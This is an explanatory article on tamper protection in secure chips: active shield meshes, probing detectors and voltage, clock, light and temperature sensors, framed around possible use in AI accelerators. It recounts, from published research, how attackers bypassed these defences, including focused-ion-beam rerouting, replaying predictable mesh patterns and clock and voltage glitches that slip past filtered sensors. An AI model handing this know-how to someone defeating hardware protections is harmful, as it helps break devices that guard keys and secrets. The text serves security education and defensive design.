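# Shield Meshes and Tamper Sensors on Secure Chips: How They Work, How They Have Been Bypassed, and What They Would Add to AI Accelerators

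## What do shield meshes and tamper sensors protect, and against whom?

A secure chip is an integrated circuit that stores a secret, usually a cryptographic key, and computes with it without revealing it, even to the device's owner. Examples include the chips in bank cards, phone SIMs and pay-TV cards, and the security chips on computer motherboards. There are billions of them, according to *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of the textbook *Security Engineering* (Anderson, 2020). Cryptography protects the messages that go in and out of such a chip, but it doesn't protect against someone who opens the package and puts a needle on a wire inside.

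Shield meshes and tamper sensors defend a chip against someone who physically attacks it. An active shield, or mesh, is a set of wires in the chip's upper metal layers that carry monitored signals, so a cut or short raises an alarm. A tamper sensor is a circuit that raises an alarm when light, supply voltage, clock or temperature leaves its permitted range. Much of the public knowledge of both comes from the smartcards of the 1990s. Both are now candidates for use in AI accelerators, the processors that train and run AI models.

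### Where the secrets are

A chip is built on a flat piece of silicon called the die. The transistors occupy one face, the front side, in a layer far thinner than the die. Above them are several levels of metal wiring separated by insulator, then a thin protective coating called the passivation. The opposite face, the back side, is bare silicon. Smartcard processors in 1999 mostly had two metal layers and features of 0.5 to 1 micrometre. By 2007, seven layers were typical, with features of 0.13 to 0.18 micrometres. A mesh takes up one of the top metal levels, so it covers the front and leaves the back exposed.

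An attacker who wants a key stored in a chip's memory can get it more easily from the bus, the bundle of wires between the memory and the processor. In *Design Principles for Tamper-Resistant Smartcard Processors* (1999), Oliver Kömmerling and Markus Kuhn wrote that reading the memory cells one by one is usually impractical, whereas everything the processor fetches from memory passes over the bus. Some manufacturers scrambled the bus, but most of the scrambling Kömmerling and Kuhn had seen was a simple reordering of the lines, which was easy to spot under a microscope. The industry also at one time recommended that cards verify their whole memory after every reset, which sent all of their code and data across the bus, where an attacker could read them.

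For common ciphers such as AES and RSA, a recording from one bus line can be enough to reconstruct the key, unless the designers have masked the computation. Later chips encrypt their memory, which leaves attackers fewer places to read the key, but the circuit ordinarily still has to work with the real key at some point.

*Probing Attacks on Integrated Circuits* (Wang, Forte and colleagues, 2017) lists targets besides keys, including firmware, random numbers and the configuration data that determines who may do what with the device. The configuration data matters because an attacker who can force a signal as well as read it may not need the key, since changing the one bit that locks the chip could be enough.

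### Non-invasive, semi-invasive and invasive attacks

In a non-invasive attack, the attacker works through the chip's own contacts without opening the package. Some attackers apply an abnormal voltage or a clock pulse that is too short, to try to make the processor skip an instruction. Others record how much current the chip draws while it computes. Neither method damages the card. Kömmerling and Kuhn observe that once such an attack works on one type of card, repeating it on another card of that type usually takes seconds, with equipment that can pass for an ordinary card reader, so the owner may never learn that someone has copied the key.

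In an invasive attack, the attacker removes the package, breaks through the passivation and makes electrical contact with the wires inside. Reading or forcing a signal through such a contact is called probing. Invasive attacks take hours or weeks in a specialised laboratory and destroy the packaging, but they require little prior knowledge of the product.

In 2001, Skorobogatov's *Semi-Invasive Attacks* named the class of attacks between non-invasive and invasive ones. A semi-invasive attacker opens the package to expose the die but leaves the passivation intact and touches no wires, using light, X-rays or electromagnetic fields to act on the transistors. The equipment costs much less than a probing laboratory. A year later, Skorobogatov and Anderson reported that a photographer's flashgun mounted on a microscope could make selected transistors misbehave.

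The defences divide roughly along the same lines. Voltage and clock sensors protect against non-invasive attackers, light sensors against attackers who have exposed the die, and the mesh against attackers who probe the chip with needles. Few people can mount an invasive attack, but the mesh still matters because stopping one can protect a whole product line. Kömmerling and Kuhn had often seen pay-TV pirates open a few cards with expensive methods, then use what they learned to build a cheap non-invasive attack on all the others.

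### The focused ion beam and its price

Attackers needed only needles and a laser to probe the chips of the mid-1990s. To reach finer and deeper wiring, they need a focused ion beam (FIB), a failure-analysis tool that resembles an electron microscope but uses ions, typically gallium, instead of electrons. A weak beam produces an image, a stronger one mills the surface away, and with the right gas in the chamber the beam deposits metal or insulator. The operator can therefore cut a wire in a finished chip, add a new one, or bring a buried signal to the surface, where a needle can reach it. In 1999 the beam was already as narrow as 5 to 10 nanometres and could make holes twelve times as deep as they were wide.

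Changing the wiring of a finished chip in this way is called a circuit edit. Chip designers use circuit edits to test a correction on a faulty prototype before manufacturing a new batch. Eurofins' *FIB Circuit and Debug* (2017), a service laboratory's brochure, advertises cutting and connecting signal lines and making probe pads. Attackers want the same operations, so efforts to keep the tool away from them are unlikely to succeed.

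Nor does price keep them out. In 1996 a machine cost several million dollars, according to Anderson and Kuhn (1996), in *Tamper Resistance*, a paper that shares its title with the later chapter, but attackers on small budgets could already rent time from semiconductor companies. Kömmerling and Kuhn, three years later, gave a price of under half a million, counted more than a hundred organisations that had one, and put rental at "a few hundred dollars per hour". Recent rates for companies look much the same:

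| Laboratory | Period | Company rate per hour |
|---|---|---|
| University of Connecticut | 2023 | $100, or $200 with an operator |
| University of Utah | from April 2026 | $144 |
| North Carolina State University | from June 2026 | $263, plus $184 for an operator |
| Clemson University | 2026/27 | $175 |

These figures come from UConn's *REFINE Lab Service Center* (2023), Utah Nanofab's *Electron Microscopy & Surface Analysis Lab Rates* (2025), NC State's *Pricing* and Clemson University's *Billing Rates*. After inflation, an hour of instrument time has become cheaper since 1999. However, these rates are for general laboratory instruments, and a modern processor may need something better. Thermo Fisher, which makes these tools, sells one dedicated circuit-edit system for chips of 14 nanometres and above and another for those below 7. Time on the second presumably costs more.

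Beam time is a small part of an attack. Someone also has to work out which wire to target. According to Anderson's chapter, skilled reverse engineers are the scarce resource, now that anyone can rent the equipment and buy software that reconstructs a circuit from images.

In 1991, IBM engineers sorted attackers into clever outsiders, knowledgeable insiders and funded organisations, assuming that the best tools belonged to the last group. That ranking is less useful now that clever outsiders can rent those tools. Skorobogatov (2010), in a set of lecture slides titled *Tamper resistance and hardware security*, used a scale from the same IBM work to estimate that protection lasts weeks to months for an ordinary smartcard and years for military and bank equipment. He called the levels relative because some products that their makers sold as very secure turned out to have flaws, and because better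 tools lower the level of everything already on the market.

### Why pay-TV came first

Early smartcards had no serious attackers. Anderson recalls that in 1986, when he worked in banking, a vendor argued in a sales pitch that its card must be secure because the machinery for making it cost $20 million. Industry executives later told him that no customer would pay for real security until about 1995. Nobody had a motive to attack phone SIMs, because a person who broke into his own SIM could only charge calls to his own account.

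Satellite television gave people a motive to break the cards that unlocked its channels. An operator's signal covered all of Europe, but the operator had usually bought film rights for only one or two countries and could sell cards only there. Viewers elsewhere had no legal way to subscribe. In 1993 *Star Trek*, which people across Europe had watched for years on British satellite channels, was encrypted, and by Anderson's account many keen engineering students started looking for weaknesses. Selling forged cards was also legal in some countries; Canada outlawed it only in 2002.

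Pay-TV cards were also attractive targets because they often shared one universal secret key. An attacker who extracted it from one card could make any number of counterfeits, whereas breaking a bank card gives access to one account. Kömmerling and Kuhn report that, from around 1994, attackers reverse-engineered almost every type of smartcard processor in European pay-TV systems, and later in American and Asian ones, and used what they learned to make and sell clone cards.

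Anderson and Kuhn say the critical question for any protected device is whether an opponent can get unsupervised access to it. A bank's security module sits in a computer room where staff can watch the service engineer, so fairly simple measures may be enough. A pay-TV customer, as Anderson puts it elsewhere, has the master key on his own premises, and the operator does not trust him with it. A pirate can buy several cards, take them home and ruin most of them while learning how they work. Anderson and Kuhn cite the experience of a Cambridge laboratory, where reverse-engineering a chip took about six specimens.

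Card makers first tried switching between many keys, then moved the cipher into dedicated hardware, but pirates found ways around these defenses. According to Anderson's history, the chipmaker STM introduced the first protective shield on a card chip in 1995.

### Detection, alarm, response

A mesh protects a secret only if something detects the intrusion, the detection raises an alarm, and the alarm triggers a response that puts the secret out of reach before the attacker gets to it. An attacker needs to defeat only one of these steps. Kömmerling and Kuhn found cards whose mesh detected a breach but only set a flag in a status register, leaving the application software to check the flag and erase the memory. A common way of reading out a card involves disabling the part of the processor that decodes instructions, and a processor in that state never runs the check. Wang and colleagues similarly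 complain that shield designers usually consider the problem solved once the circuit produces an alarm bit, though an attacker with an ion beam can remove that bit.

How drastically a device should respond to tampering depends on how much damage a break would do, and engineers classify devices accordingly. A tamper-evident device shows afterwards that someone has opened it. A tamper-resistant device makes it hard to extract the secret. A tamper-responsive device acts at once to stop the attack. Evidence of tampering is often enough in banking, where the bank can revoke a stolen key. It would have done little for pay-TV, because the pirates themselves held the cards that would show it, and a few compromised cards could defeat the whole system.

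A device that detects tampering usually erases its keys and other secrets, which is called zeroisation. The idea is older than electronics. Navies weighted their codebooks so that they would sink, and the Russians printed one-time pads on cellulose nitrate so that they would burn fiercely. The security modules that banks use to check PINs store their keys in memory that needs battery power to retain its contents, and opening the lid trips a switch that cuts the power and erases the keys.

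Anderson and his students attacked the IBM 4758, the most elaborate descendant of these modules, between 2000 and 2005. They never found a way through its hardware, although they did find flaws in the banking software that ran on it. A module that erases itself when frozen may not survive delivery, because an aircraft hold can get as cold as −40 °C. Anderson's group bought some on eBay, and they were dead on arrival.

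A smartcard has no room for a battery, so it must store its keys in memory that keeps its contents without power. Losing power destroys the key in the bank's module, but the card needs power to destroy its keys, and it gets power only from a reader. While the card lies unpowered on a laboratory bench, no current flows in the mesh, the sensors measure nothing, and no circuit can erase anything. An attacker can therefore disable the zeroisation mechanism before switching the card on. Kömmerling and Kuhn concluded in 1999 that no really effective short-term protection existed against a carefully planned attack with an ion beam.

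The mesh on a card is thus more like a seal that the chip checks at power-up than a burglar alarm. With STM's 1995 shield, for example, the chip would sense any break or short at power-up and overwrite its keys. Before then, the attacker has to either leave a mesh that passes the check or disable the check.

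## How does an active shield notice that a wire has been cut?

A digital shield sends bits along its wires and checks that the same bits arrive at the other end. Wang and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which a pattern generator, a small circuit under the mesh, produces a stream of bits. One copy of each bit travels through the top metal layer along a wire that winds back and forth over the protected area. A second copy goes to the same destination through a lower layer, where an attacker can't reach it without first getting through the mesh. At the far end, a comparator, which needs only a few logic gates per wire, raises an alarm if the two copies differ.

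If an attacker mills a hole that severs the top wire, the generator still drives its own end, but nothing drives the far end. The far end keeps its leftover charge or drifts with noise from neighbouring wires, and the comparator reads this as a 0 or a 1. The reference copy keeps changing, so the two soon differ. A short between two mesh wires also causes a mismatch, because one of them delivers the wrong bit as soon as the generator sends them different values.

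This check takes fairly little circuitry for each wire, but a mesh of many independent wires needs a driver and a receiver for every one. *Random Active Shield* (Briais, Cioranesco and colleagues, 2012) describes a control circuit for 4,000 wire segments that took up 3,607 slices (blocks of logic) on a programmable chip, compared with 13,244 for a complete cryptographic system with a 32-bit processor. The mesh wires are also slow. In the 130-nanometre process the paper studied, every vertical connection between metal layers adds about one ohm of resistance, and a mesh may have a great many of them. The slowness matters little, since the comparator can wait longer before it samples.

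A digital shield rarely raises false alarms, because a wire made slightly too thin still delivers a 1 as a 1. Secure-IC's product sheet *Active Shield* advertises a digital shield that chipmakers can license, which needs no calibration and transfers to any manufacturing process. This tolerance is also the main weakness. The comparator checks only the value of the arriving bit, so it cannot distinguish a bit that took a different route from one that went through the whole mesh.

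### Guessing the bits

An attacker who has cut a wire and can't restore the connection has to guess the missing bits. If the generator's bits are truly random, each guess is right with probability 1/2, and earlier bits don't help predict later ones. The chance of surviving k checks is 2^-k, which is 1 in 1,024 after 10 checks and about 1 in a million after 20. On average the alarm sounds at the second check. Leaving the wire loose does no better, because whatever value it reads as also has a 1/2 chance of matching each bit.

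If the wires carry independent bits, each additional wire the attacker cuts halves the chance of passing a check. An attacker who cuts ten wires must guess ten bits correctly every time, and so has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing even the first check.

This depends on the bits being unpredictable. If the pattern repeated every 8 bits, an attacker who guessed the first 8 correctly could repeat them forever, so his chance of going undetected would never fall below 1 in 256, however long the chip ran.

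| Checks to survive | Random bits | Pattern of 8 bits, repeating | Constant bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |
| 8 | 1 in 256 | 1 in 256 | 1 in 2 |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1 in 256 | 1 in 2 |
| 1,000 | 1 in about 10^301 | 1 in 256 | 1 in 2 |

The protection is even weaker than 1 in 256 odds would imply. If every chip of the same type uses the same 8 bits and the attacker can tell which check set off the alarm, each failure reveals one bit, so he ruins at most eight chips before he has the whole pattern. If the pattern repeats, he may not need to ruin any, because he can record one cycle from an intact mesh wire, and those are the easiest wires on the chip to touch.

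Real products have been this weak. IOActive's *Infineon / ST Mesh Comparison* (2010), a security company's blog post, describes the mesh on smartcard chips from STMicroelectronics (ST) as a single monitored wire zigzagging across the die, with grounded wires in between. On the newest chips in the comparison, the signal on that wire looked analog, but a few minutes of testing showed that the sampling end only had to stay at logic 1. This matches the last column of the table, and the attacker didn't even have to guess.

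A long pattern can still be predictable. A common small generator is the linear feedback shift register, a chain of one-bit stores that computes each new bit by combining some of the old ones. With 32 stores it can produce more than four billion bits before it repeats, but the rule connecting the bits is so simple that anyone who records 64 consecutive bits can work it out and calculate the rest. Wang and colleagues warn that an attacker can reverse-engineer a small generator and feed the shield an identical pattern from outside the chip. They conclude that the generator has to be cryptographically secure, which makes it large. *Cryptographically secure shields* (Cioranesco and colleagues, 2014) uses a block cipher called SIMON to generate the bits, and Secure-IC's commercial shield also uses a block cipher.

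Even a cipher produces the same sequence after every reset if it always starts from the same state, so an attacker can record the sequence and play it back. The generator needs a fresh random seed at each power-up, which makes the wire from the chip's random number source worth attacking. Secure-IC lists cutting that wire among the attacks its mesh is meant to stop.

### Measuring the wire itself

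An analog shield measures an electrical property of the mesh, such as the resistance or capacitance of a wire, instead of sending a pattern, and raises the alarm when the value moves outside a permitted range. A cut lowers a wire's capacitance by disconnecting part of it, while a probe needle adds capacitance. Briais and colleagues call this passive shielding, although other engineers use "passive shield" for a plain, unmonitored metal cover.

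An analog shield can, in principle, detect a change that a digital comparator misses. If an attacker joins two points on a mesh wire and cuts away the stretch between them, the right bits still arrive, but the wire is now shorter and has less capacitance. According to Briais and colleagues, the attacker must therefore keep the capacitance constant while rearranging the mesh. An analog shield also takes less area, since it needs no pattern generator.

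A shortcut that bypasses part of a wire can be hard to detect because it may change the wire's capacitance very little. *The Low Area Probing Detector as a Countermeasure Against Invasive Attacks* (Weiner, Manich and colleagues, 2017) puts the capacitance of about 1.3 millimetres of top-layer wire in a 65-nanometre process at 100 femtofarads (a femtofarad is a millionth of a billionth of a farad). At that rate, a shortcut that removes 10 micrometres of wire lowers the capacitance by about 0.8 femtofarads, which is less than 1% of the total. A mesh wire may well be much longer than 1.3 millimetres, which would make the percentage even smaller. Ordinary variation between chips can easily exceed a change this small, and temperature and supply voltage shift the measurement further.

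The designer then has to choose a threshold. A tight one will sometimes cause a false alarm on an untouched chip, and a loose one lets an attacker make some changes to the mesh undetected. Briais and colleagues consider this the main drawback of analog shields and favour digital ones. Wang and colleagues expect the problem to get worse, because manufacturing variation matters more as features shrink and a more precise ion beam disturbs the mesh less.

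Briais and colleagues suggest combining the two methods by adding an analog check to a digital mesh, whose long wires have plenty of capacitance to measure, but they leave this for later research.

### Watching the bus for a probe

A third kind of detector monitors the attacker's target wires rather than the mesh. In 2012, Manich, Wamser and Sigl proposed the probe attempt detector, which works because a needle touching a wire adds a little capacitance and so slows the wire's signals. Bus lines suit the method because they run side by side and are nearly identical, so each can serve as a reference for the others.

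The detector sends a periodic signal down all the lines at once. When two lines switch at different times, a logic gate produces a pulse as long as the difference. Each pulse drains some charge from a capacitor that starts out full. If a probe slows one of the lines, the pulses get longer and the capacitor drains sooner than normal, which sets off the alarm. The capacitor adds up many tiny differences that would be hard to measure individually, but it takes up chip space and the measurement takes time.

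Weiner and colleagues replaced the capacitor with a circuit that compares how fast two lines carry a pulse. The circuit sends a pulse down both lines, deliberately delaying one, then repeats the test with the delay on the other. On an untouched chip, the pulse on the undelayed line arrives first both times. If a probe slows one line by more than the deliberate delay, the pulse on that line arrives last in both tests, and the circuit raises the alarm. To go undetected, an attacker would have to load all the lines under test equally, which is hard because probe needles take up room and each additional one makes the setup more fragile.

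The length of the deliberate delay affects both the circuit's sensitivity and its rate of false alarms. The best commercial probes add roughly 20 to 60 femtofarads of capacitance. In Weiner and colleagues' simulations, a short delay made of two inverters (the simplest logic gate) caught anything above about 10 femtofarads under nominal conditions, but once they added random differences between transistors, some simulated chips raised the alarm with no probe attached. A delay of four inverters eliminated these false alarms but raised the detection threshold to about 23 femtofarads. The loads the circuit reliably ignored and those it reliably caught were separated by a range about 25 femtofarads wide, in which detection depended on the individual chip.

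They then simulated the circuit at temperatures from 0 to 85 °C, with the supply voltage varied by ±10%, and with fast and slow transistors. In the worst combination, the original four-inverter circuit could miss a 40-femtofarad probe. After they resized one stage, it could detect such a probe, but only just. These results come from simulation, and Weiner and colleagues listed building the circuit in silicon as future work.

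A majority vote among several detectors can reduce the errors further. If each detector gives a false alarm on 1% of chips, a majority vote among five independent ones lowers the rate to about 1 in 100,000. Random differences between transistors are roughly independent, but a change in temperature or voltage tends to affect all five detectors at once, so voting does little against the errors it causes.

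Ageing can also cause errors, because transistors slow down with use. *Sensors for Data Bus Protection* (Moghadas Tabatabaei Zavareh, 2024), a dissertation written at the chipmaker Infineon, presents a probing detector for chips with features below 40 nanometres. It treats ageing as a serious problem, especially when detecting the lightest probes, such as contacts made with an ion beam. A detector sensitive enough to register 20 femtofarads of added capacitance may also respond to several years of wear. The dissertation proposes a self-test that tracks ageing, but the test relies on calibration data in the chip's memory, which the designer must also protect.

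These detectors are attractive because they are small. Weiner and colleagues' circuit is about a tenth as large as the probe attempt detector and less than a hundredth as large as a shield driven by a cipher. It also works however the attacker reached the wire, including with a needle that comes in through the back of the chip. However, it protects only the wires it monitors, and only while the test is running. Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker who understands the circuit can often reconstruct a protected signal from unprotected wires nearby, and monitoring all of those would cancel the savings in area. Such a detector is therefore useful as a second line of defence, but not as a substitute for a mesh.

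### What a good shield needs

A shield must first cover the chip's whole surface without holes, as Briais and colleagues require. One smartcard chip of the 1990s had a working mesh, but the chip's bus extended several micrometres past the edge of the mesh, where an attacker could probe it with a needle.

The wires also have to be as thin and as close together as the process allows, because an ion beam is finer than the wiring and can make a hole between two wires that are too far apart. A mesh usually sits at the top of the chip, where manufacturers generally make the wires thicker and more widely spaced than in the layers below. Moving the mesh down would allow finer wires, but it would leave everything above the mesh exposed, and a full mesh there would get in the way of the ordinary wiring.

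Manufacturing rules limit the designer further. Neighbouring wires may not run in parallel for too long because they might merge. A long wire collects charge during production and can destroy the transistor it leads to, so the mesh has to zigzag between layers. Some designers also want the top layer for power wires. Secure-IC offers to weave its mesh among them, which saves a layer, but the power wires carry no monitored signal.

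An observer should also not be able to tell the wires apart or see which pieces belong to the same wire. Someone who knows which pieces carry the same signal can join them and remove what lies between, an attack known as rerouting. According to IOActive, an attacker could usually cut away the grounded wires between the zigzags of ST's mesh without setting off the alarm, leaving only one wire to avoid. Infineon's mesh was much better. It had five zones with four circuits each, and every chip design spaced the four differently, but at high magnification an observer could still trace the four signals. More circuits, laid out at random, make that tracing slower.

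Finally, the signals must be unpredictable, for the reasons in the table. A shield needs all of these properties. If it has a single traceable wire, an attacker can shorten the wire and random bits will still reach the comparator. An attacker doesn't need to trace a mesh that always carries a 1, because they can supply a constant 1 to the comparator themselves.

### What the alarm should do

ST's chip erased its non-volatile memory if the monitored wire went low at any moment while the power was on, regardless of the clock and reset signals. But powering up Infineon's chip with a badly repaired mesh had no permanent consequences.

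A shield is easier to defeat by guessing if its alarm only resets the chip, because the attacker can try again. If a restart takes one millisecond, an attacker who needs to survive 20 checks can expect to succeed after about a million attempts, or some 17 minutes on a single chip. If the alarm erases the keys instead, he would need about a million chips. A designer who prefers a reset can compensate by running more checks before the chip moves any secret. With 40 checks, the expected wait grows to about 35 years, and at one check per microsecond the extra 20 would delay the chip's start by only 20 microseconds.

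One reason to respond mildly to an alarm is that it may be false. Erasing bank cards because of cold weather would be expensive for a bank that has issued millions of them. A digital shield gives few false alarms, so erasing is a reasonable response. Analog shields and probing detectors give less certain results. Weiner and colleagues suggest letting software evaluate their detector's result, because software can repeat the test to average out noise, then choose between a reset and a full erase. They add that this software needs protection against induced faults.

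That last condition is hard to meet. If the hardware only sets a flag, nothing happens until the processor executes the instructions that read the flag and act on it, and by then the secret may already have crossed the bus. A processor under physical attack is also a poor choice for carrying out the response, because an attacker can use a voltage or clock disturbance to make it skip the instruction that tests the flag, or can disable instruction decoding altogether, as smartcard attackers did in the 1990s.

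A stronger design wires the alarm directly to the reset and to the circuit that erases the keys, so no program has to run. Erasing non-volatile memory typically takes milliseconds, so the hardware should first stop the processor and clear the bus and registers.

An attacker who cuts the alarm wire disables the whole shield. To guard against this, a designer can have the chip test itself at every start. The chip deliberately sends a wrong bit through the mesh, and the processor stays in reset until the alarm has fired. If someone has cut the alarm wire, the test never completes and the chip doesn't start.

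## How do light, voltage, clock and temperature sensors work, and how have they failed?

A mesh detects someone who breaks through to the wires, but an attacker can also make a chip misbehave without touching a wire, by running it in conditions its designers didn't intend. A processor keeps its state in flip-flops, small circuits that each store one bit. At every tick of the clock, the flip-flops take in new values from the logic between them. The time the logic needs to compute these values depends on the supply voltage, the temperature and small differences in manufacturing. If the clock ticks early, or if the voltage drops and slows the logic, some flip-flops store a value before the logic has finished computing it.

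Engineers call a deliberate error of this kind a fault, and a very short disturbance of the clock or power supply a glitch. Kömmerling and Kuhn found glitches the most useful in practice of the fault attacks on smartcards discussed in the 1990s. Attackers usually target the instruction that acts on the result of a check, so that the program continues as though a wrong password were correct. They also target loops. A glitch can make a loop that sends out a few bytes of memory send many more, or stop a cipher after one of its many rounds of scrambling, when it is easy to break.

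### Where to put the threshold

A sensor should trigger before the logic fails, so that the chip can react before a fault spreads. Nordic Semiconductor's *Glitch detector*, a datasheet page for one of the company's wireless chips, gives this as the design goal. The threshold therefore has to lie between normal variation and the point where the logic fails. Even without an attack, the supply voltage dips whenever many transistors switch together, and chips differ slightly from one another.

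Rare noise matters because a sensor checks all the time. Suppose a voltage sensor checks a million times a second, and that the normal noise follows a bell curve. The time between false alarms then depends very steeply on the threshold:

| Distance of the threshold from the normal value, in standard deviations | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|
| 5 | 3.5 seconds |
| 6 | 17 minutes |
| 7 | 9 days |
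| 8 | 51 years |

Real supply noise is less regular than this calculation assumes, so a designer would want more margin. Raising the threshold from 5 to 8 standard deviations almost eliminates false alarms on one chip, although ten thousand chips together would still produce about one false alarm every two days. But a disturbance must then be 60% larger to trigger the sensor, which makes the sensor useless if the logic already fails at 7 standard deviations.

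Sensors also use power. Some Nordic Semiconductor chips turn on their glitch detectors automatically after every reset, and Nordic tells programmers to turn them off when they aren't in use. Programmers then have to judge which operations need protection, and the detectors can't catch a glitch at any other time.

### Clock sensors

Smartcards in 1999 took their clock from the reader, typically at 3.5 MHz, so each half of a clock cycle lasted about 143 nanoseconds. An attacker who controlled the reader could shorten a single half-cycle. Kömmerling and Kuhn considered this the simplest and most practical kind of glitch. Many manufacturers claimed their cards detected a clock that ran too fast, but the detectors were often simple filters that missed a single short half-cycle.

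A filter misses a brief clock glitch because it responds to the clock's average rate. If it averages over 100 cycles and one half-cycle shrinks from 143 to 20 nanoseconds, the average cycle gets only 0.4% shorter. No sensible threshold would flag so small a change, yet the processor has only 20 nanoseconds to finish its work in that half-cycle.

A better sensor measures every cycle. Microchip's *Clock Glitch Monitor* describes a circuit that compares each clock period with the previous one and reports an error if it is much shorter or longer. The circuit ignores small changes because its own delays vary with manufacturing, voltage and temperature. It could in principle miss a clock that speeds up gradually, since each period is close to the last. A fixed limit avoids this problem. Microchip's *Minimum Clock Pulse* describes a device that resets whenever a clock pulse is shorter than such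 a limit.

Smartcards commonly had a sensor for slow clocks as well. A slow clock doesn't cause faults, but it helps an attacker with an electron-beam tester, an electron microscope that shows the voltage on a chip's wires. In 1999 this instrument could just about follow a single wire on a card running at normal speed. With the clock below about 100 kHz, it could record every line of the bus. The simple slow-clock sensors were again filters, and an attacker could often avoid triggering them by making the high and low parts of each cycle unequal in length.

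Kömmerling and Kuhn proposed a stricter rule, under which the sensor triggers if the clock signal hasn't changed for longer than a fixed time, such as 0.5 microseconds. A normal 3.5 MHz clock changes every 0.14 microseconds, well within that limit. Even if an attacker divides the cycle unevenly, it can't last longer than 1 microsecond without triggering the sensor, so the clock can't run slower than 1 MHz. That is ten times too fast for the attack on the whole bus.

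They added that resetting the processor isn't enough, because the bus wires keep their charge after the clock stops for long enough that the microscope can read them. The alarm also has to connect every bus line and register to ground.

### Voltage sensors

A voltage sensor compares the supply with a reference and triggers when the supply leaves the permitted range. On another family of Nordic Semiconductor chips, for instance, the glitch detector resets the system when the supply voltage or the internal logic voltage falls below a safe threshold.

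Kömmerling and Kuhn found that the voltage sensors on smartcards often didn't react to very fast changes. A designer has good reason to slow a sensor down, since smoothing its input removes the noise that would cause false alarms, but the smoothing also hides short glitches. When the supply drops by an amount D for a time t, a simple smoothing filter with a time constant τ registers a drop of only

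D × (1 − e^(−t/τ)).

A 5-volt card might have a sensor that allows a deviation of 10%, or 0.5 volts, and smooths its readings with a time constant of 1 microsecond. If an attacker lowers the supply by 3 volts for 100 nanoseconds, the sensor registers a drop of only 0.29 volts and raises no alarm, although the logic has spent about a third of a clock cycle at 2 volts. Halving the time constant would let the sensor catch this glitch, but it would still miss a 50-nanosecond one and would pick up more of the chip's own noise.

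A smartcard is particularly exposed because the attacker controls both its power and its clock, and the chip has no room for large capacitors to hold the voltage steady. A larger security module can have its own battery, filters and clock generator. Smaller chips have since gained some of the same protection. According to Skorobogatov's lecture slides *Hardware Security of Semiconductor Chips* (2011), glitching had become harder by 2011 because of internal clocks and voltage regulators, as well as clock and supply monitors.

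The sensors can also interfere with one another because they share a power supply with the rest of the chip. In some of the 1999 designs, the clock sensor worked perfectly at normal voltage but ignored a clock glitch that coincided with a carefully shaped power fluctuation. For some widely used processors, Kömmerling and Kuhn identified combinations of the two that reliably moved the processor on to its next instruction and changed nothing else. An attacker could then choose which of the card's instructions to run and skip the rest, including any that checked for tampering. They concluded that software alone could do very little to prevent this. Testing each sensor separately can therefore overstate how well they protect the chip together.

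### Light sensors

Silicon produces a small current when light falls on it, and a light sensor measures this current at one spot on the chip. The sensor's threshold should be easy to set, because a chip is in complete darkness inside its package and almost any light means that someone has opened the package.

Kömmerling and Kuhn nevertheless judged light sensors "of little use", along with sensors that detect a missing passivation layer, because attackers could easily bypass them. They didn't explain how, but a light sensor has several weaknesses. Like a mesh, it does nothing while the power is off, which is when an attacker opens the package. Probing needles work in the dark once they are in place, so the attacker can switch on the chip in a dark room. He can also cover the sensor or cut its connection.

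That verdict came before Skorobogatov and Anderson's flashgun experiment, which used light to attack the chip. The attacker has to illuminate the chip while it is running, so a light sensor might detect the attack. By 2011, however, Skorobogatov was using lasers, red for the front of the chip and infrared for the back. He had found them effective on chips with features down to 90 nanometres, even though the beam couldn't single out one transistor.

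A laser pulse is bright in one spot and may be too faint to measure a short distance away, so a light sensor can miss it. If each sensor could detect only pulses that land within 50 micrometres of it, covering a chip 2 millimetres square would take a grid of about 800 sensors, each connected to the alarm. More sensitive sensors would reduce that number, but a photodiode's current also rises with temperature, so a hot chip might then raise false alarms.

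### Temperature sensors

The voltage across a silicon junction carrying a constant current falls by about 2 millivolts for each degree of warming, so the junction can serve as a simple thermometer. The sensor compares this voltage with limits for the hottest and coldest permitted temperatures.

A temperature sensor is meant to catch two kinds of attack. Heating a chip slows its logic, so it may make mistakes at its normal clock speed. Freezing it makes ordinary working memory keep its contents for longer after the power goes off, so an attacker could still read the keys from a device that destroys them by cutting their power. The temperature sensor also supports the voltage and clock sensors. Their thresholds shift with temperature, so keeping the chip within a fixed range keeps them in the conditions their designers tested.

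Temperature changes slowly, so the sensor can average many readings, and noise causes few problems. False alarms come from real temperature extremes, such as the cold aircraft holds that may have disabled the bank modules Anderson's group ordered. A wider permitted range avoids these alarms but lets an attacker heat or cool the chip further without triggering the sensor.

Little has been published about temperature sensors. Skorobogatov's slides list them with voltage and frequency sensors as a standard protection, and Kömmerling and Kuhn report no failures of them, possibly only because attackers had easier options. Skorobogatov also lists local heating as a way to cause faults, and a sensor in one corner of a chip doesn't reliably measure the temperature of a spot heated elsewhere.

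### A sensor the chip needs in order to start

An attacker can disconnect a sensor as well as a mesh. Kömmerling and Kuhn noted that an attacker could quite easily disable the slow-clock sensor, using a laser cutter or an ion beam to alter the resistor or capacitor that sets its time limit. Their remedy was to make the processor depend on the sensor at every start. In the circuit they designed, a reset works as follows:

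1. The reset signal from outside doesn't reach the processor. It only switches on a frequency divider, which slows the clock inside the chip.
2. The slow clock triggers the sensor.
3. The sensor's alarm activates the internal reset lines, which put the processor into its proper starting state.
4. The internal reset switches off the divider, the clock returns to full speed and the processor starts to run.

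The processor can't run after power-up until the sensor triggers this internal reset. To use the chip without its sensor, the attacker would need to drive the internal reset lines, release them at the right moment and deal with the divider. Each of these steps involves further changes to the wiring, and each change takes beam time and could ruin the chip. Kömmerling and Kuhn expected this to require "a large number of FIB edits", though they gave no figure and didn't report anyone trying.

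The test runs only at start-up, and it shows that the sensor responds to a slow clock, but not that the time limit is still 0.5 microseconds. An attacker who weakened the sensor instead of cutting it might still get the chip to start. A chip can easily slow its own clock, but to test a light sensor it would need a light source, or a test current that imitates one, and the attacker could attack that too. Despite these limits, Kömmerling and Kuhn recommended building every sensor against invasive attacks into the chip's normal operation, since otherwise attackers would destroy the sensor's signal or power connection.

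### How OpenTitan handles an alarm

Makers of secure chips rarely publish how their sensors connect to the rest of the chip. OpenTitan, an open-source security chip design, is an exception. According to its *Analog Sensor Top Technical Specification*, the sensors sit in a block of analog circuits that also supplies the clocks, regulated voltages and random numbers. This arrangement makes sense because the block generates most of what the sensors have to monitor.

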